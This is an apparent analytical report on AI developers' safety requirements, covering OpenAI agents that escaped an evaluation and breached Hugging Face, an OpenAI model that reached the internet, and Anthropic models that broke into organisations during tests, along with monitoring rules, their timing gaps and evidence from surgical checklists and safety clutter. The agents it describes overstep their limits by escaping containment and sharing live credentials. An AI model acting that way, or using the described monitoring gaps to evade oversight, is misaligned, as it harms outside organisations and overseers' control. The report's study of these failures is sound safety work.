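The test itself was part of the explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in. Reviewing the tasks beforehand could have led to removing any impossible ones or giving agents a way to stop.

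### What OpenAI now requires

OpenAI announced its main changes to monitoring on 18 August. Monitors must now run on all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The rule has covered all of Astra's tool use since 7 August.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

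Under this rule, the responders would have needed a reason to let the evaluation continue on 27 June, rather than a reason to stop it. They had none, since they knew the activity was real, so the rule would probably have ended the run if the system had put the alert in the most serious category. People still have to carry out the rule, though. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described flagged work as "immediately halted", which is stronger than anything OpenAI promised.

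The two half-hours can add up to an hour, and they start only when the monitors notice something. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that in frontier training an AI reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. On 11 July the agents went from uploading a malicious file to sharing live Hugging Face credentials with each other in 29 minutes. The rule can therefore prevent a breach only if the monitors catch the agents well before the final steps. OpenAI is also working on ways to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to a page.

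OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models on the monitored work, though the amount varies considerably between types of work. The estimate excludes work that OpenAI doesn't monitor, so eWeek misread it when it treated the figure as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster.

The new isolation rules require stronger barriers around any code a model writes, and network controls that still work if an agent takes over one machine or service. Projects that don't meet these rules have to wait until they do. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that however long the upgrade takes, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

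OpenAI is also rewriting its incident response procedure to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, who must join the response, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The new procedure addresses the decisions of June and July more directly than the monitors do. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, would also count failed escape attempts as incidents. That would include one that OpenAI's investigators later found, in which an agent tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May, two months before the breach.

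### Do the new monitors work?

OpenAI's evidence is a simulation and one real case. In October it replayed the July incident with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The Spanish-language outlet Diario TI pointed out that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had also used lessons from the incident to improve how well its monitors catch this kind of behaviour, so the replay was an easy test, and the next incident may look quite different.

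On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Staff had let a run continue in June, but they now worked under rules that favoured stopping. Even so, the isolation had failed again, about a month after OpenAI announced stricter standards for it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that OpenAI had disconnected the models from the internet by the time training resumed on 1 October.

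OpenAI may not yet monitor everything its rule covers. In August it required monitors on all tool-using training and evaluation for models at Sol's level or above. By late October it reported complete coverage of training and evaluation for models at Astra's level, but coverage of only "most workloads" for the wider group of models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, which presumably includes Sol. The October description may include kinds of work that the August rule left out, so an outside assessor should check whether OpenAI is meeting the rule.

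### Safety cases and reviews between stages

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for the safety documentation it wants before frontier training continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. Under them, developers should review training tasks both by hand and with AI agents, penalise models for exploiting flaws in a task, and keep transcripts that nobody can alter. The automated graders that reward a model should not see its chain of thought, because a model that earns rewards for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing.

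The guidelines call for written dissents and for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz welcomed these veto points but wanted the board and members of the technical staff included, so that the power to stop a run would not be limited to one level of management. He also doubted that the full list would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

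By November, OpenAI had added reviews between stages and approved safety cases for research jobs. The safety cases close a gap exposed by Internal Model 1, which OpenAI didn't plan to release and which a review tied to release would therefore never have covered.

Before the incident, Buhl and colleagues had already argued in a 2024 paper on safety cases for AI that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. The breach seems to have made OpenAI adopt an existing proposal, much as the thalidomide scandal helped to pass a bill that Senator Kefauver had already introduced.

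OpenAI attributes its August changes to both the breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Astra took no part in the breach. The Free Press Journal also reported the company's position that the measures were not solely a response to Hugging Face. The monitoring of evaluations most clearly comes from the breach, since that is where monitors were missing. The extra monitoring of Astra comes from the concern that it might reach the threshold. For most of the other rules, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each cause contributed.

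### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations, in incidents going back to April. According to the Anadolu Agency, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

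Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations, so the missing check was probably simpler than anything OpenAI needed. Anthropic had to confirm before each run that the test environment was set up as intended, which it could do with a checklist or an automatic test. The delay in finding the breaches suggests that Anthropic also lacked a reliable way to notice when a test had reached a real organisation.

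On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Both measures were temporary. A pause stops the immediate danger and gives staff time to look for the cause, but its lasting value depends on what Anthropic requires before work resumes.

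Anthropic also postponed pretraining (the initial stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data) for new frontier models by six weeks. The company said it made this decision independently of any safety incident, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom, which cited TechCrunch.

### Rules with no accident behind them

The major developers have rules to guard against AI-assisted biological weapons, although no such weapon is known to have killed anyone. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In July, OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent. Neither company had established that its model had crossed the relevant threshold, and both described the step as a precaution.

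On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Although its assessment was still preliminary, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Frances Kelsey likewise refused repeatedly to approve thalidomide because evidence of its safety was missing.

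In April 2025 OpenAI set out five conditions for preparing against a harm before it happens. The AI system must have a plausible way to cause the harm, and the company must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be severe, something people could not already cause without frontier AI, and either too sudden or too permanent to remedy afterwards.

The argument depends heavily on the last condition. Chemical companies and airlines could improve their rules after each accident because their industries and most of the public survived it. An engineered epidemic could kill far more people than any industrial accident, so waiting for one would be a terrible way to learn which safeguards work.

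A company could never finish guarding against every severe and irreversible catastrophe that people can imagine, so it needs good evidence that a harm is plausible. For biological weapons, some of that evidence is historical. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and killed nobody, mainly because they used a harmless vaccine strain. Danzig and colleagues examined the cult's programme in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). The case shows that a group can have the money and the intention to kill many people but lack the skill. It doesn't show that a chatbot would supply that skill, some of which people learn only by working in a laboratory. To find out whether it would, developers need experiments, such as comparing what novices achieve with and without a model's help.

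These experiments matter even more once the rule is in force. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could ask whether a proposed rule would have stopped it, but a biology rule can't be tested that way. Ten years without an attack could mean that the rule works or that the danger was never real. If good experiments kept finding that models gave novices little useful help, the case for the rule would weaken, however severe the harm it was written to prevent.

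Companies can also foresee a danger but not where it will arise. In its framework, OpenAI anticipated models capable of serious cyberattacks and called for tests of that ability, but its agents attacked Hugging Face during one of those tests.

The latest anticipatory proposal has a measurement problem. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called on developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before building systems that pass each of a series of agreed thresholds. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. That focus is sensible after the events of July, and OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

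OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. InfoCom reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures. OpenAI has given a good reason for the rule, but a developer could still dispute whether the rule applied to its model.

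The table lists the incidents, including the smaller one at OpenAI in September, and marks where the link between an incident and a new safety requirement is based on a company's own claim.

| Incident | Missing or inadequate check | What followed | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft skipped the joint safety board's review | No requirement clearly traced to it | None |
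| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | No launch test for sycophancy; testers' doubts carried too little weight | Explicit approval of behaviour before each launch; qualitative evidence can block a release | Company's own claim |
| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face, July 2026 | No monitors on the evaluations; staff let a run continue after an alert | Wider monitoring, the 30-minute rules, stronger isolation, new escalation rules, safety cases and stage reviews | Company's own claim; OpenAI also cites Astra's abilities |
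| OpenAI model's internet access, 20 September 2026 | Configuration error in the isolation | An 11-day pause, then training without live internet access | Company's own claim |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models, disclosed July 2026 | Misconfigured evaluations | Halt to external cybersecurity evaluations; pause in higher-risk training environments | Inferred from timing and subject |

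## Do sign-offs, checklists and safety documents reduce harm?

The richest evidence on a procedural safety requirement comes from operating theatres. An accident can show that a check was missing, but to learn whether the check works, researchers have to compare many cases with and without it. This is rarely possible for explosions or epidemics, but it is possible for surgery because surgeons around the world perform more than 200 million operations a year, and complications are common enough that researchers can see a change in the rate within months.

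### Three studies of the surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist borrows an idea from aviation. The surgical team stops at three points to go through its 19 items: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms aloud who the patient is, where the surgeon will cut, whether the patient has had antibiotics and, at the end, whether anyone has left a sponge inside. Everyone also gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses mention anything that worries them.

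Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, including hospitals in Seattle and London and a rural district hospital in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

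The researchers did not randomise, because staff who used the checklist in one theatre would have carried the habit into the next. A before-and-after comparison also picks up anything else that changed in the meantime, so they kept the whole study under a year to limit this problem. Complications fell at all eight hospitals, and the overall result held when the researchers left out any one of them. But each hospital had a local investigator leading the project and managers who supported it, so these were not typical hospitals. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Results were similar with and without an observer in the theatre, though staff without an observer still knew about the study.

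*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, published in 2015 by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues in Norway, reports a *stepped-wedge* trial covering 4,475 operations in two hospitals. Five surgical specialties started without the checklist and switched to it one after another, in random order. At any given time the researchers could compare specialties that had switched with others still waiting, which helps to separate the checklist's effect from a general improvement in care.

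A later analysis of the trial found that complications fell significantly and patients left hospital sooner (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019, *Causal analysis of World Health Organizationʼs surgical safety checklist implementation quality*). Deaths across the two hospitals did not fall significantly.

A 2016 review of 25 studies (*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*) points out a serious weakness in the trial. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the operations that should have used the checklist because the teams didn't comply with it. If teams mostly skipped it when a patient was in immediate danger, the remaining patients would have done better anyway. But patients in the checklist group were more likely to need emergency surgery, which would tend to hide a benefit. The review also describes a trial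 in India that randomised 700 individual patients, in which deaths and bleeding fell but the total complication rate did not.

The largest of the three studies found almost no effect. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals before adoption with 106,370 afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The risk of complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adoption and three had significantly more.

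### Why the three results can all be right

The Ontario researchers studied different patients and had different ways of finding out what happened to them.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Complications before the checklist | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Deaths before the checklist | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Patients who went home the same day | 9.9% | 61.0% |
| Evidence that staff followed safety steps | Study records of six specific steps | Hospitals' own reports of checklist use |
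| Source of data on complications | Follow-up by trained staff during the hospital stay | Administrative records |

Ontario's patients were at much lower risk to begin with (about a fifth were having eye surgery), so the checklist had fewer complications to prevent. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Even among Ontario's emergency patients, about 4.5% died before the checklist was introduced and 4.1% afterwards, a difference that was also too small to rule out chance.

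The two studies' findings on deaths are closer than their headline results suggest. Four of the hospitals that Haynes's team studied were in rich countries, including one in Ontario. Deaths in those four fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, but like the change across Ontario, this was not statistically significant. The clear fall in deaths came from the hospitals in poorer countries, where the rate halved. The studies do conflict on complications, which fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in the rich-country hospitals but hardly at all across Ontario.

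Ontario's hospitals may have adopted the checklist without using it properly. They reported using it in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010, but a nurse or other coordinator at each hospital typically decided whether a team had completed it. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted these figures in an editorial on the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Closer measurement at the checklist's eight pilot hospitals supports him. Even after the checklist was introduced, only 56.7% of patients there received all six recorded safety steps, up from 34.2% before.

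Urbach and colleagues also describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths fell only among patients whose teams had completed it. This is limited evidence that completing the checklist saves lives, because a team is most likely to abandon it when a patient is bleeding to death. The researchers think this kind of selection probably explains much of the poor outcome among patients whose checklists were not completed.

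Training could also account for some of the gap. Ontario required no formal team training before public reporting began. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 ran some kind of educational programme or special effort, but these were not standardised. Most of the other studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training, or used a much longer set of checks that ran from before the operation until discharge.

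The Ontario study also has weaknesses. Administrative records can miss complications, which would make any improvement harder to detect. Its result for deaths is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of dying to a 3% rise, so it can't rule out a 10% fall, which would be well worth having for something so cheap. But it does make a fall of nearly half, like the one in the original study, very unlikely for Ontario.

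The checklist probably helps a good deal where teams often miss basic steps and then start doing them, and helps little where a ministry orders competent hospitals to report that they use it. Newer reviews haven't settled how large the benefit is. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) covers 13 studies, none of them a randomised trial. Researchers have paid more attention to how teams use the list, though a 2022 review, *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes*, found few studies that described this. *Beyond compliance* (Habtie, Feleke and colleagues, 2025) examined how completely teams fill in the list and recommended continuous monitoring and support.

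### Random inspections in California

A checklist relies on people checking their own work. A good natural experiment on checks by outsiders comes from California, where the workplace safety agency chooses some firms for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't.

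Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries than the others and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. The larger difference in costs suggests that inspections prevented some of the more expensive injuries, though cheaper claims for similar injuries could produce the same pattern.

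The Californian inspection study is better evidence of cause and effect than the surgical study in eight hospitals. Those hospitals wanted to take part, whereas the Californian firms had no say in whether an inspector came, so the inspected firms were unlikely to have been more careful than uninspected firms from the start.

The study covered firms with a single plant, and large companies with their own safety departments might respond differently. It also can't show which part of an inspection helped. An inspector notices hazards, can order the firm to fix them and can start the process of fining it, and managers may tidy up because they expect another visit. Applying the result to OpenAI's outside assessors is therefore risky, because they can't fine anyone. If most of the benefit in California came from the threat of a penalty, their reviews will achieve less.

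### Safety cases and the problem of rare disasters

Nobody could test safety cases in this way against the disasters they are meant to prevent, because those disasters are too rare. Suppose one in a thousand oil platforms without a safety case has a disaster each year, and a safety case halves that rate. A trial that randomly assigned safety cases to 100 platforms and left another 100 without would need roughly 70 disasters to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The 200 platforms would have about one disaster every seven years, so the trial would take more than four centuries. By comparison, the surgical study in eight hospitals recorded nearly 90 deaths in under a year.

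The accident record isn't much more help. No British oil platform has had a disaster on the scale of the 1988 Piper Alpha fire since the government required safety cases in 1992. But none had one between the start of British offshore oil production in 1975 and that fire either, without the rule. Britain also changed much else after the fire, including which regulator was in charge, so even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to the documents.

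Researchers can instead count smaller events, such as gas leaks, which happen often enough to compare. A fall in leaks after operators wrote their safety cases would be encouraging, but researchers would learn little from it about the defences that matter once a large fire has started. For example, counting leaks on Piper Alpha would not have shown that the sprinklers were blocked.

The argument for safety cases therefore relies heavily on accident investigations such as Lord Cullen's. It is reasonable to believe that a safety case would have exposed the managers' complacency about Piper Alpha, but this is a judgement about one company, made in hindsight. Managers determined to reassure themselves might have written a safety case that did so.

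A safety case at least contains claims that someone can test without waiting for a disaster. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the usual arguments in safety cases for advanced AI are that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop it from causing harm, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. If a developer relies on its monitors, for example, an outside team can stage attacks and count how many the monitors catch. That would test the argument in the safety case, but it wouldn't show that writing the safety case made the developer any safer.

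### What the ratings of AI developers measure

The evidence on AI developers is much thinner, and a good deal of it consists of grades for published documents. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

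These scores are useful for finding gaps, such as most of the companies not mentioning an executive in charge of risk. But a high score can't show that a company is safe, because the researchers checked only whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether anyone kept it. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers also cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card although the company had promised in its framework to share test results.

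They suggest that better frameworks could make a substantial difference to safety, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". Nobody has established this correlation. The ratings also differ. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it counted safety research and other practices as well as promises.

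The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also assesses more than the frameworks. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety benchmark results and the record of serious incidents. Anthropic received a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The institute relies mainly on public information and what companies tell it, and acknowledges that it can't verify their claims.

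Such a grade can miss a lot. The panel saw evidence up to 3 June 2026 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, largely because it ran a broad range of tests and used outside testers. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. None of the six risk assessment indicators covers whether a developer can contain the models it is testing.

One incident doesn't show that the ranking is wrong. A company that runs dangerous tests more often has more chances to have an accident, while a company that runs none could earn a bad grade and never appear in the news. For the same reason, checking whether highly rated companies have fewer incidents wouldn't help much. The comparison would also cover only nine companies, whose models differ greatly in ability, and the more open companies probably disclose more of what goes wrong.

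### An insider's account of Anthropic's policy

Some of the best evidence that a framework changed a company's behaviour comes from Holden Karnofsky. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks as they now are. A jailbreak is a way to trick a model into helping with something it should refuse, in this case chemical and biological weapons.

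Researchers at Anthropic developed classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, largely because the policy put pressure on them to do so. The classifiers could protect people only once they were in use, so other teams had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Somebody also had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and decide which customers deserved an exemption. Companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same protections.

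The people involved had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many of the departments to coordinate the work. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy, some people would have prioritized preventing jailbreaks and others would not, and protection would have been weak.

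An insider can explain how a policy works in a way that no outside rater can. Karnofsky advised on many of these decisions, and he describes specific tasks that colleagues could confirm or dispute. His account is also partly critical. He is unsure whether the resistance to jailbreaks was worth the effort, and he says the policy increased Anthropic's security capacity but may have drawn attention away from many small, dull improvements. He led the rewriting of the policy in 2026, which gave him a reason to emphasise the old version's faults. He was also one of the people behind the original idea, which gave him a reason to find that it had achieved something.

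He can't know what Anthropic would have done without the policy. The company might have built similar defences because of bad publicity, customers' demands or the law. Outsiders could partly test this by trying the same jailbreaks on models from companies with and without a comparable commitment, although those companies would differ in other ways too.

Even if he is right, he has shown only that the policy improved a safeguard, not that it reduced harm. He says that more than nine months after Anthropic introduced these protections, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk they guard against was high. The benefit could be very large, or the classifiers could mostly be stopping people who would have failed anyway.

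### When a procedural requirement works

The clearest successes come from requirements that make people take a protective step they would otherwise often miss. In the eight pilot hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% before the checklist to 83% after it. At one hospital in a poorer country, that share rose from 30% to 96%, and the rate of wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. A new form can improve little if staff already take the step almost every time.

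This explanation doesn't fit every hospital. At one hospital in a rich country, about 94% of patients received all six recorded steps before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings may have helped the team work together, or staff may have taken more care because they were in a study. Removing the briefings because they added no technical check might therefore remove what reduced complications.

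Changing the work along with the paperwork also helps. Three of the pilot hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating theatre instead of on the wards, where delays were frequent. The checklist prompted that change, which would keep helping even when a team rushed through the list. Similarly, a written commitment at Anthropic led engineers to build classifiers that run whether or not anyone remembers the policy.

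Someone independent of the people being checked should assess whether a requirement is working. Ontario hospitals publicly reported nearly perfect compliance, but their patients did about as well as before. In California, inspectors visited workplaces to check for themselves. An AI developer's report of complete monitoring coverage is, like the Ontario figures, unverified until an outsider checks a sample of the work.

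None of these studies tested a senior person's approval on its own, so they offer little direct evidence that sign-offs reduce harm. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide suggests that sign-offs can help, but it is a single case. The studies also deal with frequent harms, such as infections and workplace injuries, where people soon learn whether a safeguard is working. For rare catastrophes, a developer can only test the steps meant to prevent them, for example by staging a model's escape and checking whether monitors detect it and staff then stop the run.

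## When does a safety requirement stop helping or do harm?

A safety requirement can stay in force for years without making anyone safer. In 2018 the safety researchers Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker named this problem *safety clutter*, meaning activity done in the name of safety that does not make the actual work safer. A form that nobody reads is the obvious example, but a meeting, a job title or an approval can also be clutter.

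### How clutter builds up

*Safety clutter*, a 2026 University of Colorado study by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, credits the four with identifying three mechanisms of safety clutter. One is *duplication*, which means doing several things that serve the same function. A supervisor told the Colorado team that a crew had heard about the danger of heat in three meetings in one day, all for the same task.

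*Generalisation* means applying a rule outside the setting it suits, as when office staff have to follow procedures meant for dangerous work in the field. Australian construction companies need a "safe work method statement" only for high-risk work, but a union representative interviewed for *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) complained of statements that covered parking a car and walking to the site gate.

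*Over-specification* means adding detail until a simple precaution becomes hard to use. An employers' representative in the same study mentioned method statements of 60 to 90 pages. The representative said that because nobody reads them, companies now also give workers a short card, often called a "Take 5", on which they assess the same hazards again before starting. According to Lim and colleagues, *Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022) argued that these cards may be clutter too where companies use them badly.

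Clutter accumulates because adding a requirement is much easier than removing one. After an accident, a manager who adds a form looks responsible and rarely has to show that the form will work. A manager who wants to remove it must show that nothing bad will follow, which is nearly impossible if the accident is rare. Fear of blame can also keep a procedure in place whether or not it works. One regulator told Lim's team that companies may keep old procedures because they fear being blamed if they change one and somebody then gets hurt.

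Trevor Kletz's warnings about forgotten accidents suggest that some caution about removing requirements is sensible. But a company that demands evidence only for removals assumes that a useless requirement does no harm.

### What the construction studies found

Lim's team, at RMIT University in Melbourne, interviewed 18 people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Half worked for contractors, and the rest came from clients, regulators, trade unions, an employers' association and a consultancy. The interviewees described nine features of clutter, which the researchers grouped into practices that add nothing, practices that companies take too far, and practices disconnected from the work. One company had fitted its vehicles with equipment that tracked their location continuously, but still made drivers fill in a journey management form.

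The Colorado researchers also held three sessions of about seven hours with a panel of 29 construction safety professionals. One researcher then spent about 200 hours on 11 building sites, following 26 people, mostly supervisors and foremen, as they worked. The team sorted what it found into 11 types of clutter in four families.

| Family | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Overcomplicated, overdone, repetitive | An online hazard assessment that takes 45 minutes and includes many steps irrelevant to the job |
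| Irrelevant | Wrong people, wrong time or place, results that nobody uses | A pre-job meeting in a trailer, long before the work starts |
| Inaccessible | Unreachable, crowded out by trivial items, buried in a system | Lessons from past incidents in quarterly files that staff give up searching |
| Invalid | Based on a false assumption, obsolete | Training for new staff on tasks that the job no longer includes |

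Raheemy and colleagues apply these labels to parts of an activity, not all of it. A system for reporting near misses may be worth having even if managers demand more reports than anyone can read. The team thinks better design could remove most of the waste, except in the invalid family, where the practice has no sound basis.

The researchers studied this because the rate of deaths and serious injuries in North American construction has stopped falling, despite decades of investment in safety management. They argue that low-value forms take attention that supervisors need for planning dangerous work and checking physical safeguards. This is plausible, but neither they nor Lim's team measured injuries, and the researchers say more evidence is needed to show that clutter causes injuries.

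### How clutter does harm

The most direct harm is lost time. One person in the Colorado study spent more than an hour and a half every morning on four overlapping forms. An Australian contractor described weeks in which perhaps 70% of the time went on administration and 30% on looking at the site. Safety staff can't notice a missing guard rail while they are in an office. Holden Karnofsky had a similar worry about Anthropic's earlier policy, which he thought crowded out small security improvements.

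People who have to complete too many forms may also stop thinking about what they are confirming. This can lead to *surface compliance*, which means meeting the letter of a requirement without achieving its purpose. The same Australian contractor said that workers sometimes click "yes" to every item on a form, and guessed that at least half the time they have skipped some of the precautions. Such a form is worse than none if a supervisor relies on it instead of checking in person. Someone who has clicked through 20 pointless questions will also probably not slow down for an important one.

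A long chain of approvals can make it unclear who is responsible. Raheemy and colleagues give the example of a work permit that needed signatures from four departments, although only one had relevant oversight. The other three could do little but trust their colleagues, and the one qualified person might have checked less carefully because three others were also signing. Employers can also use paperwork to shift blame after an accident. Union representatives told Lim and colleagues that employers point to a missing signature or a broken procedure to blame a worker instead of the way they organised the work.

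Long documents also make warnings easy to miss. A consultant in the Australian study said companies add to a document after every incident and never take anything out, until "by trying to cover everything, we cover nothing". Repetition also makes such documents hard to keep accurate. One contractor's rules for working at height appear in so many places that a single change in the law can require 20 updates, and if staff miss one, workers get conflicting instructions.

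### Can staff recognise clutter?

Nearly all of this evidence is what people believe about their own work. In *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value*, Halligan, Janes and Conner (2023) surveyed healthcare staff in Britain and Australia, who often named paperwork, duplication and "intentional rounding" (nurses visiting every patient on a schedule) as low-value. A nurse who has found every patient well on hundreds of these visits may think them useless, even though finding one patient collapsed on the floor could justify them all.

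Personal experience tells people almost nothing about whether a check prevents rarer accidents. Suppose that without a check, one site in a thousand would have a disaster each year. Somebody who worked at such a site for 40 years would have only about a 4% chance of seeing a disaster, even if nobody ever did the check. Most people's working lives would look the same whether the check was excellent or worthless. The most important safeguards at an AI developer protect against accidents of this kind, so researchers' complaints that such a review has never found anything should count for little.

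Staff are much better judges of other things, such as how long a form takes to fill in and whether anyone has ever replied to it. If nobody reads the form, it can't warn anybody, however serious the danger it describes. It may still help by making the person who fills it in think, as a written technical basis might have done at Flixborough.

*Decluttering occupational health and safety management systems*, from RMIT University in Australia, accepts that removing clutter is risky without evidence that it won't have unintended consequences. It therefore calls for contractors, clients, regulators and unions to decide together what to remove. Researchers there have also developed a method for mapping a process step by step to find where clutter arises. Deciding together would fill some gaps in knowledge, since a regulator who has investigated deaths across a whole industry may know the reason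 for a check that puzzles everyone on site. But a group can agree and still be wrong, especially about an accident that none of its members has seen.

Raheemy and colleagues instead propose removing the wasteful parts of an activity and keeping the rest. A company that merges three meetings about heat into one still warns the crew, so it does less damage if it has misjudged what was wasteful. But repetition can be useful, because a second person may catch what the first missed. The researchers therefore looked for cases in which an apparently repetitive step had led to a useful discussion or decision, and adjusted their definitions to allow for them. They don't claim to have measured whether any activity prevents injuries.

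Better evidence may come from the Australian project. SHINe's *Safeguard conference* (2026) reports that in June the researchers were testing the effects of their method on real construction projects. The funders of SHINe, the RMIT research network behind the project, include large construction companies, which would save money if much of their paperwork proved unnecessary. A published comparison of injuries, including any increases, would help to answer doubts about that financial interest.

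### The supermarket experiment

Sidney Dekker had already been involved in a more direct test. At a talk to managers and safety staff, he asked why companies with competent managers didn't drop the rules and let people do their jobs. A member of the safety team at Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, suggested trying it. *The Woolworths Project* (Oberg, 2017) describes the 12-month trial that followed, which Griffith University researchers ran in 30 stores.

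Ten stores carried on as before. Ten others dropped all safety processes, procedures and rules that state or federal law did not require. Another ten did the same and also sent their managers to workshops on a different approach to safety. The 20 stores that dropped the rules could keep any part of the company's monthly "safety pack" of checklists and activities, but 19 stopped using it.

The researchers collected 546 surveys and 550 emails from store managers, and observed staff at work. Staff in the stores without the rules thought their managers were more active in dealing with safety concerns. One store decided that its box cutters were badly made and dangerous, and got permission to try different knives. Staff in the stores with workshops felt significantly more in control of safety than staff in either of the other groups. Because one of those groups had dropped the rules without holding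 workshops, the workshops probably account for at least part of that gain.

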